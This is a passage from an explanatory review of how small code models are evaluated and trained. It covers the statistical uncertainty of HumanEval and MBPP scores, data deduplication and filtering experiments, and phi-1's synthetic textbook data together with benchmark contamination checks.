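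Papers use pass@1 for results from either greedy decoding or sampling, and the choice between the two can matter more than the choice of temperature. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the CodeGen model that they list as 2B solved 24.4% of HumanEval with greedy decoding, but its best average over 200 sampled programs was 18.4%. WizardCoder-CodeLlama, a fine-tuned 34B model, scored 73.2% with greedy decoding and 61.6% with sampling. SantaCoder scored higher with sampling, at 16.6% compared with 14.6% for greedy decoding.

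### How big a gap has to be

Even with identical test settings, a score depends on which problems the benchmark happens to contain. HumanEval's 164 problems are a small selection from all the short Python exercises that someone could have written, and another 164 would give a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

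At a score of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164), or about 3.9 points, on HumanEval's 164 problems and about 2.2 points on MBPP's 500 test problems. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so a HumanEval score of 50% is compatible with a true ability from about 42% to 58%.

The formula treats each problem as either solved or unsolved. The true uncertainty is smaller when a model solves many problems only some of the time and the team averages over many programs. But generating more programs can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few problems.

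The difference between two models' scores combines the uncertainty of both. When both models score near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points on HumanEval and 3.2 points on 500 MBPP problems. If only the two total scores are known, the gap has to be about 11 points on HumanEval, or 6 on MBPP, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Near 5% or 95%, the standard errors are less than half as large, so a smaller gap is enough.

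Comparing the models problem by problem can detect smaller gaps than comparing their total scores, because both models face the same questions. Problems that both solve or both fail give no evidence about which model is better. Suppose one model solves 90 HumanEval problems and another solves 80, a gap of 6 percentage points. If they disagree on only 14 problems, with 12 going to the first model and 2 to the second, equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. If they have the same totals but disagree on 60 problems, split 35 to 25, equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 25% of the time.

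Cassano and colleagues found two score differences of similar size, only one of which was statistically significant. Codex scored 2.3 points higher in JavaScript than in Python, which was not significant (p = 0.43). Its TypeScript score fell by 2.5 points when they replaced the precise types in the prompts with a generic one, which was significant (p < 0.001). Presumably the small change to the TypeScript prompts left the results on most problems unchanged, while switching languages made Codex do better on many problems and worse on many others.

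Readers can't make this comparison from most published tables, which contain only totals. But Zan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both released the programs their models wrote, so readers can make it for those models.

### Stricter tests: HumanEval+ and MBPP+

A program can also pass a benchmark's tests and still be wrong. Liu and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT was asked for a function that returns the sorted, unique elements two lists share. Its function sorted the elements and then converted them to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. HumanEval's few tests happened not to catch the error.

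To find such errors, the team built EvalPlus, the toolkit behind most of the earlier 7B and 8B scores. It generates extra tests in several steps:

1. ChatGPT sees a problem's reference solution and some existing test inputs, and it writes about 30 new inputs meant to be difficult.
2. A program makes small changes to these inputs according to their type, for example by adding 1 to a number or by repeating or removing an item in a list. It produces up to about 1,000 inputs per problem.
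3. Hand-written rules, which the team added to 83 of the 164 problems, discard inputs that the function was never meant to handle.
4. The system runs the reference solution and the model's program on each input, and the model fails if the answers differ.

The last step works only if the reference solutions are right, and 18 of HumanEval's had defects. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One function for checking dates lacked a pair of brackets and rejected 31 December 1999. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions. Their expanded benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per problem, up from 9.6 in HumanEval by their count.

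Scores fell for almost every model. The largest drop in pass@1 was 19.3% of the original score with sampling and 23.1% with greedy decoding. These are the greedy scores for models of similar size:

| Model | Parameters | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder | 2.7B | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7B | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| CodeGen2 | 3B | 15.9% | 12.8% |
| CodeGen | 2B | 24.4% | 20.7% |
| StableLM | 7B | 2.4% | 2.4% |
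| GPT-J | 6B | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| InCoder | 6.7B | 15.9% | 12.2% |
| CodeGen2 | 7B | 18.3% | 16.5% |
| Mistral | 7B | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| CodeGen | 6B | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| Code Llama | 7B | 37.8% | 34.1% |

The ranking within each size group stays the same, and the gaps shrink only a little. The best model with about 2.7B parameters solves about four times as many problems as PolyCoder on both versions.

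Liu and colleagues emphasize cases in which the order did change, but the changes were small. Between HumanEval and HumanEval+, SantaCoder went from two problems behind InCoder 6.7B to one ahead. Two fine-tuned versions of Code Llama 34B also overtook ChatGPT. WizardCoder-CodeLlama went from level with it to two problems ahead, and Phind-CodeLlama went from three behind to six ahead. The extra tests give a more reliable judgment of whether each solution is correct, but they do little to reduce the standard error because HumanEval+ still has only 164 problems. They also can't detect whether a model memorized correct solutions from its training data.

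The team later extended MBPP in the same way. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes MBPP+ as a stricter test of correctness and unusual inputs, with far more tests than the handful in the original. The best 7B and 8B base models changed order on MBPP+, but only 2.7 points separate the top four, which is well within the range of chance.

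### Which gaps survive

The standard error gives a rough check on the HumanEval comparisons made so far. The last column shows how large the gap would have to be for chance to be an unlikely explanation, using only the two totals:

| Comparison | Scores | Gap | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder 2.7B and CodeGen-Mono 2.7B | 5.6%, 23.7% | 18.1 | 7.4 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B and PanGu-Coder 2.6B | 6.4%, 23.8% | 17.4 | 7.5 |
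| StarCoder2 7B and Seed-Coder 8B | 35.4%, 77.4% | 42.0 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Stable-DiffCoder 8B | 72.0%, 79.3% | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B and SantaCoder 1.1B | 15.4%, 18.0% | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| BLOOM 176B and PanGu-Coder 317M | 15.5%, 17.1% | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| BLOOM 7.1B and PyCodeGPT 110M | 7.7%, 8.3% | 0.6 | 5.9 |

Differences in testing explain almost none of the large gaps between models of the same size. If PolyCoder's score rose by the full 7 points that StarCoder gained from prompting, it would still be about 11 points behind CodeGen-Mono. When Liu and colleagues ran PolyCoder and a CodeGen model of about the same size under one procedure, they found the same fourfold gap that the developers' separate reports suggest.

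Differences in testing are large enough that the best 7B and 8B models can't be reliably ranked. The small models' narrow wins over much larger ones are also better described as ties, and SantaCoder's lead over GPT-NeoX disappears if one uses the 14.0% that Gunasekar and colleagues report for SantaCoder. A tie is still remarkable when one model is so much larger than the other.

Code Llama 7B's rank in the earlier comparison is also in doubt. Hasan and colleagues measured 30% on HumanEval, while Liu and colleagues measured 37.8%, which would put it slightly ahead of StarCoder2 7B instead of behind. The two teams may have tested different versions of Code Llama, since Meta released several, including one with extra Python training. Even with the higher score, Code Llama is about 40 points behind Seed-Coder.

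## How much does cleaning the training code raise scores?

When models of the same size score 40 points apart, the gap has to come mostly from how developers trained them. Zan and colleagues rank clean data among the main reasons because strong models share certain cleaning practices. A better test is to train the same small model several times, changing only the cleaning, and compare the scores. Several teams have done this since 2022, with models of 350 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

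Removing near-duplicate code helped most, raising pass@1 on HumanEval by about a quarter in the first of these experiments. Most filters that teams added afterwards raised scores by a few points or not at all, and one popular filter made the models worse.

### How developers remove copies

Much of the code on GitHub is duplicated, because programmers copy whole projects to work on separately and paste files from one project into another. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) downloaded 137 million GitHub repositories to build *The Stack*, a public code dataset, and found that only about 10% of the 51.76 billion files were unique.

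Exact deduplication removes extra copies of identical files. The software computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that is always the same for the same content, and keeps one file per hash. For the OpenCoder models, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (*OpenCoder*, 2024) keep the copy with the most GitHub stars (roughly, likes from other users) and the latest update.

A single changed character defeats this method, so a file whose only difference is the year in its copyright notice counts as new. Near-deduplication catches such files by measuring how similar two files are, usually with the Jaccard similarity:

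J = (number of different words that appear in both files) / (number of different words that appear in either file)

Suppose one file contains only `def add(a, b): return a + b` and another only `def add(a, c): return a + c`. Ignoring symbols and repeats, the first has the words def, add, a, b and return, and the second has def, add, a, c and return. They share 4 of 6 different words, so J is about 0.67. Kocetkov and colleagues count two files as near-duplicates when J is above 0.85, so these two would both pass. (They also drop files with fewer than 10 words, which would remove both.)

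Computing J for every pair of files would take far too long. The Stack has 23.6 million Python files with permissive licenses, meaning licenses that put few limits on reuse, and those files form about 280 trillion pairs. Kocetkov and colleagues use two shortcuts, called MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing:

1. MinHash turns each word in a file into an effectively random number and records the smallest. Every word in the two files combined is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the files record the same minimum only if that word appears in both. The chance of a match is therefore J, or 4 in 6 in the example above.
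2. The software repeats this with 256 different random numberings, which gives each file a list of 256 numbers. The share of positions where two lists agree estimates J to within a few hundredths.
3. Locality-sensitive hashing cuts each list into bands and puts files that agree on a whole band into the same bucket. With 32 bands of 8 numbers, for example, two files with similarity s land in the same bucket at least once with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)³². That is over 99.9% when s is 0.85 and about 12% when s is 0.5.
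4. The software compares only files that have landed in a bucket together. It groups the similar ones into clusters and thins out each cluster, making sure that every file it discards resembles one that it keeps.

Removing near-duplicates cut 38.6% of the files and 53.7% of the data from the permissively licensed part of The Stack, even though the exact copies were already gone.

The result depends on the settings. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023), who trained the 1.1B model SantaCoder, found that comparing single words gave a false-positive rate of about 20%, as would be expected when a set of words ignores their order. They switched to sequences of five consecutive words. Replacing one word in the middle of a file of 100 different words lowers J to 0.98 with single words, but to 0.90 with five-word sequences, so they also lowered the threshold to 0.7. The new settings removed another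 16% to 20% of the files.

### How developers remove poor files

The simplest filters are fixed rules. Kocetkov and colleagues took four from Codex and discarded any file with

- an average line length above 100 characters,
- a line longer than 1,000 characters,
- letters and digits making up less than 25% of its characters, or
- words near the top suggesting that a program generated it.

Rules like these remove few files. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that filtering and removing benchmark problems shrank its near-deduplicated Python training data from 64.3 to 60.4 GB. The number of files fell by less than 1%, so the discarded files were probably much larger than average.

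Huang and colleagues went much further, with more than 130 filtering rules. Some apply to any text, such as limits on file size. Others apply to all code, such as limits on average function length, or to a single language, such as limits on how often a Python file uses `pass`, a statement that does nothing. They also edited files they wanted to keep, cutting the copyright notices that opened over 15% of code files and replacing passwords and email addresses with placeholders.

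Filters can also use a model to judge each file. *daVinci-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the training of a 3B general model, treats this as a deeper level of processing than rules because a model can judge qualities, such as educational value, that no simple pattern captures. Like rules, these filters can only keep or discard a file. Having a model rewrite the file is a different technique, closer to synthetic data.

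ByteDance's filter for *Seed-Coder* works in three steps:

1. The team sampled 222,066 code files and asked a large model, DeepSeek-V2-Chat, to rate each from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. Auto-generated code, configuration files and files that were mostly data were to get a zero.
2. They fine-tuned a 1.3B model to predict these ratings, because running the large model on all of GitHub would have cost too much.
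3. They scored every file with the small model and dropped the lowest 10% or so, which left about a trillion unique tokens.

The ByteDance team argues that rules miss problems a reader would catch. Their example is a tidy, well-commented Python function that prints "Freezing" only if the temperature is both below 0 and above 1, which never happens. The file would pass a rule that rewards comments and clear structure, but it isn't clear that a 1.3B scorer would reject it. On 1,178 test files, the scorer's ratings were off by an average of 0.91 points, and it had particular trouble recognizing files that deserved a zero, which a filter most needs to catch.

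### The Stack experiment

Kocetkov and colleagues trained 350M-parameter models from scratch on several versions of their Python data. Each model had the same architecture and settings and processed 235.9 billion tokens. All the data had already been through exact deduplication and the four Codex-style rules, so the experiment measures the added effect of near-deduplication. The team also trained a model on CodeParrot, an older public dataset that other developers had near-deduplicated.

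They generated 200 programs per problem at two temperatures and reported the better result:

| Python training data | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All licenses | 13.11% | 36.67% | 17.41% | 53.59% |
| All licenses, near-deduplicated | 16.60% | 44.00% | 22.99% | 61.00% |
| All licenses, near-deduplicated, benchmark files removed | 17.34% | 45.52% | 21.82% | 58.28% |
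| Permissive licenses | 10.99% | 27.21% | 11.60% | 44.99% |
| Permissive licenses, near-deduplicated | 13.94% | 37.00% | 15.94% | 54.69% |
| Permissive licenses, near-deduplicated, benchmark files removed | 12.89% | 36.01% | not tested | not tested |
| CodeParrot, near-deduplicated | 11.23% | 30.37% | 6.31% | 45.44% |

Near-deduplication raised pass@1 on HumanEval by about 27% of its original value on both the all-license and the permissive data. On MBPP, the gains were 32% and 37%, respectively. Each HumanEval gain is only five or six problems, too few to rule out chance on its own, but scores rose in all eight comparisons in the table.

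The contamination test also roughly shows how much scores vary by chance. After training, the team found that about 290 files in each near-deduplicated corpus contained the text of a HumanEval problem. They removed these files and trained two of the models again. One HumanEval score rose by 0.7 points and the other fell by 1.1, while the MBPP score fell by 1.2. Changes of about a point are therefore probably noise, whereas near-deduplication raised pass@1 by 3 to 6 points.

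Kocetkov and colleagues suspect that contamination mattered so little because few files were contaminated and small models are unlikely to memorize them. They searched only for exact copies of the problem text, so paraphrased problems and solutions without the problem text could have remained. A larger model might also have benefited more from the contaminated files.

Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so the models with smaller datasets made more passes over their data. Near-deduplication cut the permissive Python data from 191 GB to 80 GB. If a token averages about three characters, the model trained on the full permissive data made roughly four passes over it, and the model trained on the near-deduplicated data made roughly nine.

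The second model scored higher despite the extra repetition, probably because it trained on each file equally often. In the raw corpus, a file with 50 slightly different copies appears 50 times as often as a unique file. Kocetkov and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models use part of their capacity to memorize repeated text. The experiment measures the combined effect of removing near-duplicates and having less data, so scores might have risen more if the team had replaced the removed files with new ones.

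The choice of source files mattered at least as much as near-deduplication. The CodeParrot model and the near-deduplicated permissive model had the same size, token count and rules, but the permissive model scored two and a half times as high on MBPP. Across all the models, pass@1 ranged from 10.99% to 17.34% on HumanEval and from 6.31% to 22.99% on MBPP.

### Four more filters, tested on SantaCoder

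Ben Allal and colleagues asked what further cleaning could add. Their starting corpus of 268 GB of Python, Java and JavaScript had already been through near-deduplication, the basic rules and the removal of benchmark problems. They trained a 1.1B model on it for 118 billion tokens, then trained the same model four more times, each time with one additional filter:

- The stars filter kept only files from repositories with at least 5 GitHub stars.
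- The comments filter dropped files that were less than 1% or more than 80% comments.
- Stricter near-deduplication used the five-word sequences and the threshold of 0.7.
- The tokenizer filter dropped files with very few characters per token, which were usually of poor quality.

These are the results on the Python problems:

| Filter | Data removed (all three languages) | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@100 |
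|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12% | 36% | 27% | 67% |
| Stars | 69% | 10% | 31% | 24% | 63% |
| Comments | 20% | 14% | 38% | 30% | 69% |
| Stricter near-deduplication | 20% | 13% | 37% | 31% | 71% |
| Tokenizer | 5% | 14% | 36% | 28% | 68% |

Stricter near-deduplication raised pass@100 by 1 to 4 points on both benchmarks in all three languages. The comments filter raised HumanEval scores by up to 2 points but lowered the score on the Java version of MBPP by 2, and the tokenizer filter made little difference. Gains this small are hard to tell from noise in any one comparison, so the evidence for stricter near-deduplication is that it raised scores in every comparison.

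The stars filter lowered pass@100 by 3 to 6 points. This surprised Ben Allal and colleagues because earlier teams, including PolyCoder's developers, had used stars as a sign of quality. The filter removed over 60% of the data, so the model's repetition of the remaining files may explain some of the drop. The researchers concluded that those files were also less useful, because the star-filtered model was already behind on HumanEval early in training, when it had had little time to repeat anything.

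One plausible reason for the star-filtered model's lower scores on Python exercises is that few people star practice scripts and homework solutions, which are probably the closest thing on GitHub to HumanEval problems. The model did slightly better than the baseline at writing docstrings for existing functions, which Ben Allal and colleagues attribute to the larger share of Python in its training data. That larger share makes its lower scores on the exercises more surprising.

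The final SantaCoder combined the comments filter and stricter near-deduplication with twice as much training, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of the filters.

### OpenCoder's tests of stars and deduplication

Huang and colleagues repeated the stars test with two 1.5B models, and again the model trained on unfiltered data did better. The star-filtered model had the lower training loss, however. They attribute this to a loss of variety, which made the filtered data easier to predict but less useful for learning to solve problems. Training loss is therefore a poor way to compare models trained on different data.

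Developers still filter training code by GitHub stars. Qin and colleagues required at least 10 stars for the GitHub code they collected themselves, and the ByteDance team required at least 100 for the repositories that supplied Seed-Coder's commit data (records of changes to code). Neither team reports that filtering by stars improved its model's scores.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether to deduplicate single files or whole repositories. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), which describes a family of open code models, had deduplicated whole repositories because removing single files can break up a project. Starting from 485 million Python files, Huang and colleagues kept 99 billion tokens when they deduplicated by repository and 33 billion when they deduplicated by file. More than half of the 99 billion were in files that exactly matched another file.

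A 1.5B model trained on code deduplicated by file scored much higher on HumanEval and MBPP than one trained on code that kept projects intact, though it had a third as much training data. However, both benchmarks consist of self-contained functions, so they don't test whether keeping projects intact helps a model work across several files, which was DeepSeek-Coder's reason for doing it.

A third OpenCoder experiment compared The Stack v2, the dataset used to train StarCoder2, with RefineCode, which Huang and colleagues built themselves. They trained a 1.5B model on each for up to 600 billion tokens, and the RefineCode model learned considerably faster. This suggests that training data explains part of the wide HumanEval gap between StarCoder2 7B and OpenCoder 8B. But RefineCode also includes code-related web pages, so its advantage doesn't come only from cleaning.

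### Letting a model choose the files

Wei, Han and Samdani (2024) provide the clearest test of model-based filtering in *Arctic-SnowCoder*. They first trained a 1.3B code model for 500 billion tokens on code that had been through only basic filtering, deduplication and the removal of benchmark problems. They then continued training on files that a scoring model had picked from the same corpus, and finally on synthetic code.

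Before settling on a scorer, they built four and used each to pick about 10 billion tokens. They trained the model further on each selection and, as a control, on 10 billion random tokens:

| Extra training data | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 33.9% |
| Random files | 15.9% | 30.7% |
| Files that a model rated as educational | 19.5% | 27.8% |
| Files resembling high-quality synthetic code | 19.5% | 33.9% |
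| Files resembling educational code and instruction data | 21.3% | 37.3% |
| Files resembling high-quality synthetic code and instruction data | 22.0% | 40.2% |

The best scorer beat random selection by 6.1 points on HumanEval and 9.5 on MBPP. Judging by the totals alone, chance is an unlikely explanation only for the MBPP gap. Still, these are large gains from 10 billion tokens after 500 billion.

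Educational value was an unreliable measure of quality. Training on files that a model had rated as educational improved the HumanEval score but gave a lower MBPP score than training on random files. Microsoft had used a similar filter for phi-1.

Wei and colleagues also measured how well each scorer could tell solutions to benchmark problems from random code. The scorers that did this better generally led to models with higher benchmark scores. They concluded that high-quality data is data that resembles the tasks the model will face. On this view, a filter that raises HumanEval scores may be selecting more code that looks like HumanEval, and a filter for some other kind of programming would choose different files.

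To extend this stage to 50 billion tokens, the team could either use more files or repeat the best ones. One pass over the top 50 billion tokens gave 17.4% on HumanEval and 41.5% on MBPP. Four passes over the top 12.5 billion gave 26.2% and 40.2%, and five passes over the top 10 billion gave 20.1% and 43.9%. The HumanEval score varies too much to identify the best number of repeats, but repeating the best files did at least as well overall as using more files.

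Other evidence on model-based filters is less detailed. The ByteDance team tracked benchmark scores while training on data filtered only by minimal rules and on data also filtered by their 1.3B scorer, and they present the comparison as evidence that the scorer works. Qin and colleagues conclude from their experiments that deeper processing of the training data systematically improves a model's abilities, but their levels of processing range from simple filters to synthetic data, so this conclusion isn't about filtering alone.

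### Measuring the effect of each file

Stars, comments and educational ratings are all guesses about which files will help. Xing, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection for Code Large Language Models*, tried to measure the help directly. They trained a 1.1B model on 100 billion tokens of code, and then computed an influence score for each of 20,000 new files:

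influence = (loss on benchmark solutions before) − (loss after one training step on the file)

A positive score means the file made the model better at predicting correct solutions. Loss on these solutions was a good stand-in for pass@1. Over 20 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the rank correlation between the two was 0.96 on HumanEval and 0.92 on MBPP.

Xing and colleagues continued training on the 10,000 files with the highest influence and, separately, on the 10,000 with the lowest. The high-influence files generally produced the better model across seven programming tasks. This comparison overstates the method's benefit because it compares the best half of the files with the worst half instead of a random selection. The team also measured influence using solutions from the same benchmarks they used to score the models, so the files were selected to suit the test.

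Their other findings help explain why simple filters disappoint:

- **Influence depends on the task.** A file's influence on HumanEval had no notable correlation with its influence on MBPP, although both consist of short Python exercises. The correlation between the Python and C++ versions of HumanEval was above 0.5.
- **Influence changes during training.** The correlation between influence scores at 20 billion and 100 billion tokens was only 0.26, compared with 0.69 between 80 billion and 100 billion.
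- **Python files vary the most.** On average, Python files helped with Python HumanEval no more than files in other languages did, but their influence varied more, so they included both very helpful and very harmful files.

Common measures of quality predicted these influence scores poorly. Average influence tended to fall as GPT-4o's rating of educational value rose from 1 to 4. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model, had no consistent relationship with influence. Xing and colleagues also tried predicting influence with a smaller model, which would reduce the compute enough to score a full corpus, but the predictions were too inaccurate to select good data.

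### Whether the gains shrink

The gains from removing copies shrink with further deduplication. The first round of near-deduplication raised pass@100 by 7 to 10 points in the Stack experiment, and the stricter second round gained 1 to 4 points with SantaCoder. The two experiments used different model sizes and languages, but a smaller second gain is to be expected, since the first round removed over half of the permissive data and the second removed only about a fifth of its starting data.

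Selecting files that resemble the benchmark seems to be an exception, since Wei and colleagues got large gains from it on code that was already clean. But they kept only about 2.5% of their corpus for each 10-billion-token selection, so this is closer to choosing a new training set than to cleaning the existing one.

Cleaning also can't explain one of the largest gaps between models of the same size, CodeGen-Mono 2.7B's 23.7% on HumanEval against PolyCoder's 5.6%. According to Ben Allal and colleagues, the PolyCoder and CodeGen teams both removed only exact copies from their data, so near-deduplication isn't the reason for the gap. Even if PolyCoder's score had risen by the full 27% that near-deduplication brought in the Stack experiment, it would have reached only about 7.1%.

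## Can textbook-style synthetic data make a small model match a large one?

Some developers go further than cleaning their data and use a strong language model to write new training data for a weaker one, or to rewrite existing code. The best-known result is phi-1, a 1.3B model Microsoft released in 2023. It solved 50.6% of HumanEval, while the 15.5B StarCoder solved 33.6%, or 40.8% with its special prompt.

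Phi-1 roughly matched a model twelve times its size on short Python exercises. But its whole lead over StarCoder came from problems that resemble the exercises it was trained on, and the gains from synthetic code have often shrunk or disappeared on other tests.

### How Microsoft built phi-1

Gunasekar and colleagues suspected that most public code is poor material for learning to program. In random samples they found files that made no sense without other files, files that only set constants or configured windows, and useful logic buried in badly documented functions. They wanted data more like a good textbook, and put together three datasets:

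- **Filtered code, about 6 billion tokens.** They started with over 35 billion tokens of Python files from The Stack and posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts". A simple classifier then learned to predict these ratings and filtered the rest.
- **Textbooks, under 1 billion tokens.** GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote passages that mix explanation with code. One defines singular matrices and then gives a function that checks for them.
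- **Exercises, about 180 million tokens.** GPT-3.5 also wrote some 880,000 small Python functions, each with a docstring. One returns the letters of a word that a player has not guessed yet.

The hard part was getting varied text, because a model given the same request many times writes much the same thing each time. The team varied the topic and intended audience of the textbooks, and the function names in the exercises. They kept other details of how they made the data secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't rebuild the dataset exactly.

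They pretrained phi-1 on the filtered code and textbooks for about 51 billion tokens, roughly eight epochs, and then fine-tuned it on the exercises. Pretraining took under four days on eight GPUs, and fine-tuning took another seven hours. By the usual rule, pretraining used 6 × 1.3 billion × 51 billion ≈ 4.0 × 10²⁰ operations. That is less than the 6.3 × 10²⁰ used for PolyCoder, which scored 5.6% on HumanEval. StarCoder, which trained on about a trillion tokens, used over 200 times as many operations as phi-1.

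### Which ingredient mattered most

Gunasekar and colleagues trained several versions at two sizes, adding one kind of data at a time:

| Parameters | Training data | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 350M | Unfiltered code | 12.19% |
| 350M | Filtered code | 17.68% |
| 350M | Filtered code and textbooks | 20.12% |
| 350M | Filtered code and textbooks, then exercises | 45% |
| 1.3B | Filtered code and textbooks | 29% |
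| 1.3B | Filtered code and textbooks, then exercises | 50.6% |

The exercises contributed by far the most despite making up less than 3% of the data. They added about 25 points at 350M parameters and about 22 at 1.3B. Filtering added 5.5 points, or nine problems, and the textbooks added four problems. Neither gain is large enough on its own to rule out chance. The evidence for filtering is a little stronger than the nine-problem gain alone, because the model trained on unfiltered code had stopped improving even after about 200 billion tokens, while the model trained on filtered code passed it after about 76 billion.

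The exercises also raised the score more than size did. The 350M model trained on the exercises beat the 1.3B model trained without them by 16 points, while nearly quadrupling the parameters added less than 6 points when both models were trained on the exercises.

A follow-up report on phi-1.5, *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), compares three more models with 1.3 billion parameters on both benchmarks. The model trained only on web data scored 17.2% on HumanEval and 27.3% on MBPP. The one trained without web data, mostly on synthetic text, scored 34.1% and 37.7%, and the one trained on both scored 41.4% and 43.5%. The third model had a larger training set than the other two, so data quality doesn't fully explain its lead. But at the same model size, the synthetic data roughly doubled the HumanEval score, and adding web data still helped.

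### Do the exercises teach the test?

All of phi-1's 880,000 exercises have the same form as a HumanEval problem. Gunasekar and colleagues say the exercises are meant to align the model with this kind of task. Some may be near-copies of HumanEval problems, since GPT-3.5 could have been trained on the benchmark, which is online. Even if none are, phi-1 may have become good at one format instead of at programming.

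Gunasekar and colleagues first checked for copies by searching for 13-word sequences that appeared in the docstrings of both an exercise and a HumanEval problem. They found four matches, all false alarms. In one, both texts happened to define the frequency of an integer as the number of times it appears in the list.

This search can't find a reworded problem, as the researchers acknowledge. One HumanEval problem asks for the two numbers in a list that are closest to each other. One of the exercises asks for the two closest holes on a line, given their positions, and its solution is nearly identical.

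Reworded test problems can escape an overlap search and still raise a model's score. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a model paraphrase the HumanEval problems and solutions until a search for ten-word overlaps no longer flagged them. Fine-tuning Code Llama 7B on the paraphrases raised its HumanEval score from 32.9% to 67.7%, about the same as GPT-4's at the time. Even training on solutions translated into C raised the score from the same baseline to 45.7%.

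A better reply to the objection is to test the model on new problems. A separate team at Microsoft, with no access to the exercises or the final model, wrote 50 problems that they thought unlikely to appear in real code or in exercise books. One asks for a function that sorts two lists, joins them, squares every other entry, drops the small values and removes duplicates. GPT-4 graded each answer from 0 to 10, so a nearly correct program earned partial credit:

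| Model | Parameters | New problems | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 1.3B | 52% | 51% |
| StarCoder | 15.5B | 51% | 34% |
| phi-1-small | 350M | 45% | 45% |
| CodeGen-Mono | 16.1B | 38% | 29% |
| phi-1 without exercises | 1.3B | 37% | 29% |
| Replit | 2.7B | 37% | 22% |
| CodeGen-Mono | 350M | 19% | 13% |

Gunasekar and colleagues write that phi-1 again scored significantly higher than StarCoder on problems designed to be unfamiliar. But its lead on these problems was one point, compared with 17 on HumanEval, and StarCoder also moved ahead of phi-1-small.

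The benefit of the exercises clearly carried over to the new problems, though, where they raised phi-1's score by 15 points, compared with 22 on HumanEval. Phi-1-small still scored more than twice as high as CodeGen-Mono 350M, which has the same number of parameters and was trained on far more text.

Gunasekar and colleagues add that fine-tuning helped phi-1 use libraries that the exercises don't cover, such as one for making games, but their evidence is a handful of hand-picked examples. They also report that grammatical mistakes in a prompt lowered phi-1's performance substantially. In one test, the model wrote a three-layer neural network correctly but failed when asked for four layers, until they added an import line to the prompt.

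### The pruning test

The most informative test is to remove the exercises that resemble HumanEval problems and train the model again. Gunasekar and colleagues used two measures to find these exercises. One compares numerical representations, computed by a small CodeGen model, that capture the general meaning of the two programs. The other compares the programs' syntax trees, which record structure but ignore the names of variables and functions.

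They repeated this with four thresholds for how closely the syntax trees had to match, from 95% down to 80%. The 95% threshold removed 42,500 of the 879,500 exercises, and the 80% threshold removed 354,000, including many that were only vaguely similar to HumanEval. At each threshold, they also divided the HumanEval problems by whether the original set contained a similar exercise.

The paper gives the results as percentages, which convert to these numbers of solved problems:

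| Match threshold | HumanEval problems | Original phi-1 | Retrained phi-1 | StarCoder, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71 similar | 58 | 53 | 41 |
| 95% | 93 not similar | 25 | 30 | 27 |
| 90% | 93 similar | 59 | 48 | 45 |
| 90% | 71 not similar | 24 | 26 | 23 |
| 85% | 106 similar | 66 | 56 | 50 |
| 85% | 58 not similar | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| 80% | 116 similar | 69 | 61 | 53 |
| 80% | 48 not similar | 14 | 13 | 15 |

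After the heaviest pruning, the retrained phi-1 solved 45.1% of HumanEval, while StarCoder solved 41.5%. Gunasekar and colleagues call this a large margin and conclude that contamination didn't cause phi-1's good performance.

A skeptic could argue that phi-1, with 1.3B parameters, beats the 15.5B StarCoder only on problems similar to its training exercises. The original phi-1 solved 15 more problems than StarCoder, and at every similarity threshold, the similar problems account for at least 14 of that 15-problem lead. The two models were practically level on the rest. After the heaviest pruning, the retrained phi-1 solved 27.1% of the 48 problems least like the exercises, slightly behind StarCoder's 31.2%.

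The problems with similar exercises are probably the more common kinds of problem, and therefore easier for any model. StarCoder, which never saw the exercises, solved 46% of the 116 similar problems and only 31% of the other 48. The retrained phi-1, which had not seen the similar exercises either, solved 61 of the 116, compared with StarCoder's 53. Retraining halved phi-1's lead on these problems, from 16 to 8, which suggests that near-copies did not supply all of it. Some of the drop may simply come from losing 40% of the exercises.

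The problem sets are too small to settle the matter. On 48 problems, two models scoring near 30% would have to differ by about 18 points, or nine problems, before chance became an unlikely explanation. The actual gap is two problems. The overall lead of six problems out of 164 could also easily be chance. Retraining adds noise too. At the 95% threshold, the retrained model solved as many problems overall as the original, but five fewer in one group and five more in the other.

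The test supports a tie between phi-1 and StarCoder on HumanEval after pruning, which is remarkable for a model of phi-1's size. It doesn't address the concern that the exercises share HumanEval's format, because the remaining 525,000 still train the model to turn a docstring into a short function.

Gunasekar and colleagues also saved a copy of phi-1 every 1,000 steps during fine-tuning and kept the best of the six, but they don't say which test they used to choose it. If it was HumanEval, phi-1's score on that test is probably a little too high.

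### How much contamination is there in ordinary training data?

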